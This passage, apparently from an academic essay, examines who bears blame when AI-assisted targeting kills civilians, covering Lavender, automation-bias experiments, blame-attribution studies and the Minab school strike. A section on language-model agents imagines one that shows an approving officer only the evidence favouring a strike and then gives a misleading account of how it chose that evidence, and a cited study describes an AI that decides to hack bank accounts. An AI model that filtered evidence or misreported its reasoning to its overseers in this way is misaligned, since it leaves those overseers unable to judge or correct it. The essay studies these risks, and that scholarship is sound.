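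About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the program's selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to act on the ratings without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about twenty seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually from a recording of his voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was an error, because the groups' military wings had no female members. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". The army still separately assessed how many civilians a strike might kill before carrying it out.

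If this is accurate, the officers knew who each target was supposed to be and roughly how often the program was wrong, but not why it had picked him. Their one check, that the voice on the phone was male, would catch the error if a Hamas member had given his phone to his wife, but B. said that most mistakes happened when the member had given it to a son, an older brother or some other man. The officer would then hear a male voice, as expected, and approve.

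The error rate may have been higher than 10% for many of the strikes. B. said that when the army ran short of targets, it lowered the rating needed to mark someone as a target. People with lower ratings are presumably more likely to be civilians, so the error rate found in the original sample would no longer hold. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. This made the program more likely to pick out civilians.

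The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account, telling the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. Its longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), says that nobody may treat a person as a target solely because he is in the database. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, so the dispute is mainly about how much checking came afterwards.

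Much of the army's reply describes what its procedures require, while the sources described what they did. Both could be true if officers ignored the procedures, but the sources also said that the army had authorised the shortcut, which the reply contradicts. +972's description of the program has some support from footage it obtained of a 2023 lecture. In the lecture, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He added that humans make the decisions.

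The only evidence for the twenty-second checks is the officers' testimony, and it is unclear how long the practice lasted. One source said the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after a week or two. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, said in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that for many months the only identity check was of the target's sex.

The army's version also leaves doubt about whether the analyst's check is independent of the program. Its statement covers a second program, Habsora, which suggests buildings that may have a military use. An analyst must examine the sources behind each suggestion, but must examine additional sources only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". He can discover by rereading the same sources that the program drew the wrong conclusion from them, but he is much less likely to discover that the sources themselves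 are out of date. So an analyst could follow these rules faithfully and still be like the officer who misses all seventy stale records.

### Evidence chosen by a language-model agent

Lavender's users said the program gave them little more than a name and a rating. Newer software could give an approver a complete and well-written case for a strike. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that this may leave the approver with even less to decide. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

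She is concerned with agents in which a large language model plans a series of steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, assesses the results and continues until it reaches the goal. Armies might use one to combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture of the battlefield. Programmers decide in advance what older software will flag and when it will consult a human, but an agent can decide both as it works. If it were told in plain language that a hostage may be in one of several trucks, it could choose which cameras to check and report a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

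Such an agent also retains information from earlier tasks. If tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent may accept a weaker match the next time without consulting anyone. Two nominations that look equally well supported to the officer may then have met different standards.

Davidovic holds that a strike reflects human judgement only if that judgement helps to explain why the strike happened. The fact that the strike needed a human's approval is not enough. In her view, the purpose of the mission and the data about possible targets explain most of why a strike happens. If an agent interprets the purpose and selects the data, the approver's reasoning explains very little.

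Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a killing and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. Davidovic argues that anyone who wants to know why this happened should look at what the officer left out, not at who signed the charge. She also doubts that humans could supervise the agent's choices as it makes them, since there would be far too many to follow without another AI tool.

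Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have gone in using language-model agents. One of her main examples is Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the American company Anduril, but she knows of no public evidence that it uses such an agent. Her conclusion applies to agents that select and interpret the evidence, not to a language model that only summarises a file the officer can open.

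The best reply is that commanders have always depended on evidence selected by others. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), decision-support systems have been in use since the 1970s. Staff officers chose what commanders saw long before that. A judge also sees only the evidence that the parties bring to court, and we still regard her as judging the case. On this reply, an approver can exercise real judgement over selected evidence as long as he can question the selection and look beyond it. Davidovic's prosecutor could have asked whether the suspect had an alibi. If she didn't, her failure to ask is also part of the explanation, despite the police officer's omission.

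This is partly persuasive, but the approver has to know what to ask. Suppose an agent finds ten pieces of evidence about the house. Six suggest a command post and four suggest a family, and the agent displays only the six. An officer who weighs those six perfectly will approve the strike. If he knew that the agent displays only supporting evidence, he would trust the six much less, since it could probably find six suspicious facts about most buildings in a war zone. He could ask a human analyst why something was missing, but if he asked the agent, its fluent answer might not describe how it had selected the evidence.

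*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people can judge the system itself. An officer who has learned that an agent tends to overlook the age of records could look for the date first. Davidovic objects that overseeing a system means judging how well it performs, which is different from judging a target. That seems right about a supervisor who watches accuracy figures for a whole region, but it seems wrong about an officer who uses what he knows of the agent's weaknesses to decide about this house.

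An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that the most consequential human judgement comes earlier, from the people who set a system's parameters and decide what risk is acceptable. It warns that real-time human oversight cannot reliably make up for a badly built system. This answers Davidovic's worry that humans have lost control, but only by attributing the important decisions to those people. It therefore doesn't support the claim that the final approval absorbs their blame.

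An army could also give the approver evidence that the agent did not choose. It could have a separate team look for signs of civilians at every nominated building, or send him the latest image directly, whatever the agent had selected. Davidovic recommends keeping some of an agent's controlling rules outside the language model, and one of them could be that the officer must see any sign of civilians. An officer who then ignored the image would be careless in the ordinary way. Without such an arrangement, he may be as badly misled as the prosecutor, though the people to blame would be those who decided that he would see only what the agent selected, rather than a dishonest police officer.

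## Whether the approver's choice was free

An officer who knows who is in the house may still approve the strike because he feels he has no choice. Under the legal rule, whether he chose freely matters most in Knowing, where the approval meets every other condition. If he did not, his approval does not break the causal chain, and the people who acted before him may share the blame for the deaths. In Misled and Careless the approval is uninformed, so the database staff remain in the causal chain whether or not it was free. But the officer in Careless deserves less blame if he had no real chance to make the ten-minute check.

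Four pressures could limit the approver's freedom: military duty and orders, shortage of time, the consequences of refusing, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A pressure might leave him no free choice, or it might leave him a choice but excuse him for choosing badly. Or it might only make a mistake more likely, as rain makes a road accident more likely without excusing a driver who does not slow down.

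### Duty and orders

Hart and Honoré counted an act done under a legal or moral duty as less than fully voluntary, which helps to explain why the police's actions in *Pagett* did not relieve the gunman of blame. The idea applies most clearly when the duty leaves nothing to decide. A bailiff who evicts a family under a court order has no say in whether they leave. If a creditor got the order by lying to the court, the creditor is to blame for the eviction.

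The approver's duty is to decide. A judge has to sentence a convicted burglar, but if the law lets her choose between two years and four, the choice is hers. The officer likewise has to give an answer about the house, but he is allowed to say no. The Haifa law lecturer Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law of war permits combatants to attack enemy forces but does not require them to attack every lawful target, and that armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons.

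An approver may have discretion only on paper, though. In *Martin v Watson* (1996), a woman falsely accused her neighbour of indecent exposure, and he later sued her for malicious prosecution. She argued that the police had decided to prosecute him. The House of Lords held her liable because only she could have known whether her story was true, which left the police hardly able to exercise independent judgement. The officer in Misled is in a similar position, although nobody lied to him. But his problem is a lack of information, and he could have refused at once if someone had handed him a photograph of the family.

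Orders can remove the approver's discretion altogether. If a commander tells the officer to approve everything the software ranks above a certain score, the officer is only carrying out the commander's decision. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) note that if personnel trust software more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standard procedures, the resulting errors come from senior officers' decisions and not from the operator's bias. They apply this distinction to Lavender, where they think the targeting reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

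Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order can excuse a war crime only if the soldier was legally bound to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The officer in Knowing fails this test because an order to bomb a house that he knows contains only a family is manifestly unlawful. The officer in Misled might pass it, but he doesn't need that defence because his honest mistake already excuses him.

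### Shortage of time

Rejecting a nomination takes no longer than approving it, so a shortage of time cannot by itself force an officer to approve, though it does take away his chance to check the nomination. If a strike needs his approval, he can leave the nomination undecided and no strike happens. In a "human on the loop" arrangement, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it, so the strike goes ahead if he runs out of time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American policy group, argues that under realistic conditions this kind of oversight becomes rubber-stamping. That argument is more convincing for a supervisor who must act before the weapon does than for an officer who can wait.

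Waiting can also cost lives. If a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, an officer with ninety seconds to decide may reasonably act on evidence that would be too weak to justify striking a building that will still be there tomorrow. Such an emergency resembles *Pagett* and gives the officer a good excuse for a mistake, but the case of the house on the edge of town involves no emergency.

In Careless, the pressure is more likely to come from the length of the list. Suppose the officer has a hundred nominations and an eight-hour shift, which gives him less than five minutes for each. If twenty of them rest on old entries, he can spend ten minutes checking each of those and still have three and a half minutes for each of the others. If the nominations show how old the entries are, he spent his time badly when he skipped the check on the house, and his workload is a weak excuse. If the software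 hides the dates, he can't tell which nominations need checking, and his workload is a much better excuse.

Someone also decided how many targets the officer would have to review. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day, or about 18,000 a year. A commander who brings in such a system without adding reviewers has caused the shortage of time. He could have let most of those targets wait, since the law does not require the army to strike them. His decision therefore deserves more scrutiny the more the workload excuses the officer.

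### The cost of refusing

Courts have been reluctant to excuse killing even under extreme threats. In *Howe*, the House of Lords held that duress is no defence to murder. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 1997 in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army who helped shoot prisoners after the fall of Srebrenica. He said he had refused until his commander told him he could line up with the victims. The appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress could reduce his sentence but could not fully excuse the killing of innocent people. The Rome Statute is more lenient and allows the defence if someone acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and does not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

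An approver is unlikely to face anything like this. He might expect a poor evaluation, a transfer or a reputation for timidity. These consequences leave him free to refuse, and they are a feeble excuse for knowingly killing a family.

Incentives have more influence when the officer is unsure. The officer in Careless is comparing a certain delay with a small chance that the entry is wrong, and does not think he is choosing between his career and a family's lives. If his commander counts strikes per shift and demands written reasons only for rejections, he has a reason to approve every doubtful nomination on the list. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers treat judgement as an obligation or as friction to minimise.

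Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. A headquarters can reverse this. If the officer rejects a strike on a real command post and the militia uses it to direct an attack, his name is on the rejection. If he approves a strike on a family, investigators may blame the intelligence. These incentives make careless approvals more likely. They give the officer at most a partial excuse, and whoever designed them could have foreseen their effect.

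Records from real headquarters would show how strong this pressure is. An investigator would need to know how often each officer rejected nominations, how often a superior overruled him, and what happened to his evaluations and postings afterwards. Rejection rates alone could mislead, because if commanders transfer the officers who reject the most nominations, those who remain will appear to agree with the software. Laboratory experiments can't supply this evidence, because participants' careers don't depend on their answers.

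### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or from a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

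After advice from the AI, people with the least background in the technology changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and obscured more of the aircraft, though these rounds also came last. People who changed their answers were sometimes following correct advice, so these figures are not error rates.

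*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. In the first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. They watched a rapid series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

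The participants could not look at the marked image again, and they did not know that the robot was guessing. Their average confidence in their first answer was only 55 out of 100. If they thought the robot was more reliable than their own memory, following it was sensible. The experiment therefore resembles Misled more than Careless, where the officer could open a satellite image. Participants were less willing to reverse an answer when they had first identified civilians.

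People who could see the target for themselves behaved differently in an Australian experiment. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that 81 trainee officers watched video clips in 2024 of a person carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct label of the kind an AI system might produce, some had a wrong one and some had none. The labels made no significant difference. In the clearer clips of one scene, trainees decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. But only 27 trainees saw the blurred clips, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in poor visibility.

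It is also unclear how much of this deference depends on the adviser being a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot adviser or a human one. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48.8% of those with the robot changed their choice, as did 47.6% of those with the human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed did so again. With so few cadets, the true difference between robot and human advice could be as large as 25 percentage points, and some cadets might have changed their minds without any advice.

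If people defer to human advisers just as readily, automation bias cannot give an officer a special excuse.

### Soldiers who distrust machines

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI made little difference.

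Training may explain the cadets' better results, though the paper does not claim to prove it. The estimate adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it can't remove the effect of the three years between the two surveys or of whatever leads someone to apply to West Point.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%, and concludes that distrust was more common than bias. That probably overstates the distrust, because the trials counted seem to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 516 the paper counts.

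*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is better evidence of distrust. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information about the target removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

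The result counts against the claim that soldiers automatically obey a computer. But the study compared trust in software with trust in human analysts, and the participants could have trusted both too much. They also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. And they had not seen the software be right for months, which may matter because a review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

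Motivation seems to affect deference too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the evidence was weaker or absent when experts did their usual kind of work. An approver is an expert with a great deal at stake, but may not feel those stakes by the ninetieth nomination of a shift.

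Distrusting a system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Whether bias excuses

Suppose officers at one headquarters approve nine out of every ten false target nominations. On one reading, their approval is a step the commander can count on rather than a real decision, so he cannot use their choice to excuse himself when a strike kills a family. On another, the officers have a common failing that training and care can correct, and they still have to answer for it. Crashes are predictable at four in the morning because drivers get sleepy, but a driver who feels himself nodding off still has to pull over.

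A choice can be predictable and still free. An insurer can forecast next year's burglaries quite accurately, but each burglar still chooses to break in. Even in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, participants kept their own answer in more than 40% of their disagreements with the robot.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered a better test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Roughly, a person has control over an act if the process that led to it would have responded to a good enough reason to do otherwise. An officer who would halt a strike on seeing a photograph of children in the yard has this control, even if he often misses less obvious signs. If he would approve a strike even on a building with a red cross on its roof, he lacks this control and his approval is not a real decision.

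The comparison with the sleepy driver also counts less against the officer than it seems to, because a driver can feel himself getting tired, while a biased officer just feels that the nomination is sound. When Holbrook and colleagues' robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by an average of 16%, although its agreement meant nothing. Telling an officer to watch for a feeling he doesn't have will not help, but he can follow a routine, such as writing down his own view of the evidence before he sees the software's ranking. If his army taught him the routine and he skipped it, he is to blame for the mistakes it would have prevented. If nobody taught him, more of the blame belongs to the people who trained him.

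The organisers of an exercise can plant false nominations in an officer's list to see whether his approval is a formality. If they also varied one pressure at a time, they could see which reading fits a particular headquarters.

| Result of the exercise | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Officers approve even when the file plainly shows a family | The approval is not a real decision under those conditions |
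| They catch the errors with ten minutes but not with two | The pace is the main problem, and an officer who was free to take longer is still at fault |
| They catch errors in a human analyst's nominations but miss the same errors in the software's | Automation bias is at work, beyond ordinary trust in advice |
| They miss more errors when superiors review their rejections | The cost of refusing affects their judgement |
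| Trained officers catch most errors under the same conditions as untrained ones who miss them | Training can correct the bias, and an officer who ignores his training has a weak excuse |
| Even well-trained, careful officers miss most errors | The task is beyond what anyone can fairly demand of them |

The false nominations would have to be rare, or the officers would start looking for them. If one nomination in fifty is false and fifty officers review a hundred each, they will see a hundred false nominations in total. At two minutes a nomination, each officer would need less than three and a half hours. A hundred false nominations split between two conditions are enough to distinguish a 60% catch rate from a 30% one, but not to detect small differences.

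Whichever reading is right, a bad result would also weaken the commander's defence, because he could no longer reasonably rely on his officers' approval to protect anyone.

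## Whether people treat blame as passing from one person to another

Psychologists can test Hart and Honoré's claim that the legal rule follows ordinary judgement by describing a harm that several parties helped cause and asking people how much each is to blame. If most people's judgements match the rule, a later person's free and informed choice should remove most of the blame they assign to anyone who acted earlier. On the shared view, one person's guilt should not by itself lower anyone else's rating. People may also treat blame as a fixed total, so that any blame taken off one person must go to another.

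The answers cannot show who deserves blame, because a common intuition can be wrong. Most people might blame a foreign officer more than one of their own for the same strike, but he would not deserve more blame as a result. Still, if ordinary judgement did not follow the rule, its defenders would lose one of their two main arguments. The answers also matter because jurors, investigators and bereaved relatives bring the same habits of thought to real strikes.

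### The government and the hungry workers

In the main story in Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality*, the government of a small Eastern European country destroys farm machinery and sets fire to food stores. Hungry industrial workers hear on the government's news channel that a village has food to spare. They raid the village, steal from the farmers and kill innocent people. Some of the 78 participants in the first study read that the government had planned all this to start a war, and others read that it had destroyed the food by accident. The workers knew of no plan, so they faced the same situation in both versions.

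Participants blamed the workers less if the government had planned the raid. Average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 4.35 with the plan and 5.32 when the shortage was an accident. Average agreement that the government should be blamed was 6.27 with the plan and 5.05 without it. The decrease for the workers was close in size to the increase for the government, as it would be if blame had passed from the workers to the government.

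A larger study, with 334 participants, counts against that reading. The government now always planned an attack on a particular village, and the workers attacked either that village or another one. The workers got slightly less blame for attacking the planned village (3.89, against 4.27 for the other), without a matching increase in blame for the government (6.05, against 6.01). The government's rating was already high, though, so it may have had little room to rise.

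Phillips and Shaw then tested directly whether the manipulator had "absorbed more blame", an idea they called the conservation of moral responsibility. Across four stories, participants' agreement that the manipulator had *made* the other person act explained how far they excused that person, but how harshly they judged the manipulator did not. A repeat with 405 people gave the same result. This is a statistical pattern in people's answers, so it does not prove which thought came first.

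In a final study, participants did not think the food shortage put more pressure on the workers when the government had planned it. They apparently saw the workers as controlled from a distance, which is a doubtful reason to excuse a massacre, since the planning made the workers no hungrier.

An earlier person's bad intentions do not always reduce the blame on the person who acts later. Phillips and Shaw describe a 2008 experiment by David Lagnado and Shelley Channon in which a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call. People did not blame the centre any less if the wife had meant to kill him, though she had not planned for the call to be ignored. The people who neglected the entry for the house did not plan what the officer did either, so observers may not blame him any less because of them.

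### The tourist and the businessman

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, each with 480 participants, that tested which feature of manipulation excuses the person manipulated. In one of the six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee below. A businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and another man falls backwards, hits his head and dies. Participants rated how much each person caused the death, acted freely, was morally responsible and deserved blame. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

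The researchers added one feature at a time. The businessman's score did not change significantly when a tourist rather than a pigeon dropped the object, when the tourist dropped it on purpose, or when he foresaw that the businessman would jump. It fell a little, from 4.93 to 4.53, when the tourist wanted him to jump. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his score was 5.44 if the tourist wanted only to fluster him and 4.87 if the tourist also wanted Cedric dead.

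The last experiment produced by far the largest drop from any of these single features. In both versions, the tourist wanted the businessman to kill Cedric. In one, the tourist dropped a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded by the splash. In the other, the tourist dropped a pill containing a drug that made the businessman want to kill. When the businessman intended the death, he scored 5.42 with the nut and 3.63 with the pill. Murray and Lombrozo call this feature *bypassing* because the drug does not act through the businessman's normal reasoning and desires.

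The tourist's score rose from 5.90 to 6.50, a third as much as the businessman's fell. The scale stops at 7, so the tourist's score could not have risen by the full amount, but it rose only about half as far as it could have.

| Change in the story | Person who acted | Person behind the act | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Shaw: the shortage is planned, not accidental | 5.32 → 4.35 | 5.05 → 6.27 | 10.37 → 10.62 |
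| Phillips and Shaw: the workers attack the planned village, not another | 4.27 → 3.89 | 6.01 → 6.05 | 10.28 → 9.94 |
| Murray and Lombrozo: the tourist drops a pill, not a nut | 5.42 → 3.63 | 5.90 → 6.50 | 11.32 → 10.13 |

Blame seems to pass from one party to another only in the case of the planned shortage. But in that case the government's own conduct also changed, from clumsiness to plotting to start a war, and that is reason enough to blame it more.

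A target nomination does not bypass the officer's mind in this sense, because it changes what he believes and he still reasons from that belief. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that observers would excuse the officer in Knowing because software had nominated the house. They also provide little evidence about Misled, since the workers and the businessman in the nut-and-pill comparison knew that they were killing someone.

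### When the later person is the guiltier one

The final approval absorbs blame only if the later person's guilt clears the earlier person. Some evidence suggests that people think this way. Phillips and Shaw cite a 1981 study by Frank Fincham and Thomas Shultz, in which participants blamed earlier contributors less when the last person had voluntarily done something immoral. Other researchers they cite found that people are more lenient towards someone who gets a selfish result through an intermediary, even if he knew what the intermediary would do. This leniency goes further than Hart and Honoré would want, because their exception for people acting in concert would often apply to someone who uses an intermediary this way.

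In Murray and Lombrozo's fifth experiment, the businessman always knew that jumping up would kill Cedric, but he either accepted the death as a side effect of escaping the hot coffee or wanted it. When the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump but did not expect anyone to die, the tourist's score was 4.45 if the businessman merely accepted the death and 3.86 if he wanted it. The businessman's intent to kill therefore lowered the tourist's score by about 0.6, leaving it near the middle of the scale.

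That reduction is too large for the shared view and far too small for absorption. It better fits Adam Hosein's claim that later choices reduce responsibility without removing it. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people are judging control. A mob boss who hires a hitman has less control over the killing than if he did it himself, because the hitman might disobey.

Their fourth experiment is closer to the difference between Knowing and Misled. The businessman jumped up to avoid the coffee, and either knew or did not know that this would kill Cedric. The tourist's score was not significantly lower when the businessman knew. When the tourist had foreseen nothing, the score was slightly higher if the businessman knew (3.63) than if he did not (3.45).

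This may be only weak evidence against the legal rule, which gives so much weight to knowledge. The businessman's own score did not change significantly either, although most people would surely think worse of a man who knowingly kills someone to escape a scald. Participants may have treated his jump as close to a reflex. If so, the experiment is a poor guide to how they would judge an officer who has time to think.

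### Overseers with one option

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked the people who had made the decisions how responsible they felt. The 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. Each time the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, a screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

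The system was accurate for the first nine flights, and the right action was always available. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash on a seven-point scale.

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose from two, four or six. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash, and felt less able to foresee or understand it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so having one alternative was enough to keep the feeling of responsibility.

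Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups, so the overseers who felt less responsible had not passed the responsibility to the developer. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system did not change either, but the results include a significant difference in these ratings between the groups with one and six options.

These ratings measure how responsible people felt, not how much blame they deserved. Participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one because they had been able to choose, even though no choice could have prevented the final crash. Officers may also feel differently from volunteers with no expertise in drones and no real lives at stake.

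In the study, only the group with one option made significantly better decisions on the first nine flights. That restriction improved safety, but it was also the only one that weakened people's sense of responsibility.

An officer who must approve or reject a single nomination seems to be in much the same position as members of that group, who could also reject the only action offered. They rejected it in about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. But rejecting the strike would save the family, so the officer has a real alternative even if his screen makes approval feel like a formality.

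### Observers judging people and software

How responsible the officer feels may differ from how others judge him. *Bad, mad, and cooked*, a 2022 paper on civilian harm and military teams of humans and AI, suggests that operators may feel less responsible when they defer to automation. It calls for more research on what affects how outsiders judge them afterwards.

Some of that research now exists, though it is mostly about civilian harms. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. When the user told the system to make money by hacking, participants rated his blame at 87 and the system's at 47. When he told it only to make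 money and the system chose to hack, they rated his blame at 50 and the system's at 74.

Carro and Lagnado then described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although his request was the same. The language model got 70 and the tool 79, so total blame rose from about 123 to 177.

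Total blame also rose when the story included a developer who had failed to run security tests. The AI's rating stayed largely the same, and the user's fell, even though in this version he also left the system unsupervised. Together, the AI and the developer got more blame than the AI and the user had in the original story.

So observers do not divide a fixed amount of blame. But the total was likely to grow anyway, because each party was rated on a separate scale and few people would give a negligent company zero. The fall in the user's blame is more surprising, and it counts against the shared view, on which adding other culprits should not reduce his blame. When the researchers split the system in two, blame did not fall for the user who had ordered the hacking. Perhaps people discount a person's contribution more readily when that person meant no harm.

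If that is right, the database staff might look less blameworthy simply because an inquiry named more people and programs. No one would have absorbed their blame, and their neglect would be just as serious. This is another reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of what people deserve.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. This is the closest they came to testing the position of an approver. When the AI told the person to hack bank accounts and he did, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57, so his choice to commit the crime did not clear the AI that had proposed it. When the AI told him only to make money and hacking was his own idea, they rated his blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. That looks more like absorption, but people had little to blame the AI for in the first place, because it had only told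 him to make money.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, adapted Sparrow's example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In their version, a general sends the aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot is either a human or an AI system. They analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who worked with such systems. If Sparrow is right that a machine cannot deserve blame, participants assigned some blame to something that could not deserve it, and an army's officers could be blamed less without having behaved any better.

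None of these experiments varied what a human approver knew about a target. Researchers could do so with the three versions of the strike on the house, but asking only about the database staff would not distinguish the two views, since both can explain a low rating for the staff in Knowing. Asking about the commander who left the boastful officer on the night shift would be a better test. People might blame the commander for the deaths, as the shared view implies, or only for poor supervision.

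## The Minab school strike judged by each view

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the base. As with the house, the likely cause was an old military record that nobody had corrected. But the Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most details about the cause come from anonymous officials.

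### The strike and the investigation

ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), an agency report from the town, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who objected that only the regime had confirmed any number. The mission's count now supports the lower Iranian figure, however.

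The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. It came closest in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper told the House of Representatives that the impact was linked to an American strike. Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack.

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Centcom would investigate, and promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had it. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that the findings reached Centcom in April. A US official told him the findings had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed a further look. Other sources said that commanders had never ordered the usual full review of the imagery and intelligence. The official replied that the general's investigation replaced that review, while one source insisted that the military could have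 done both.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not published them in late November, ABC Color reports, and there is no public record of any discipline. That week a Tehran court held the first hearing in a civil case brought by relatives of the dead, who are seeking compensation from the US government.

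### An old record and a new target list

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the cause. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described many small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. Hindustan Times credits the reporting to Bloomberg.

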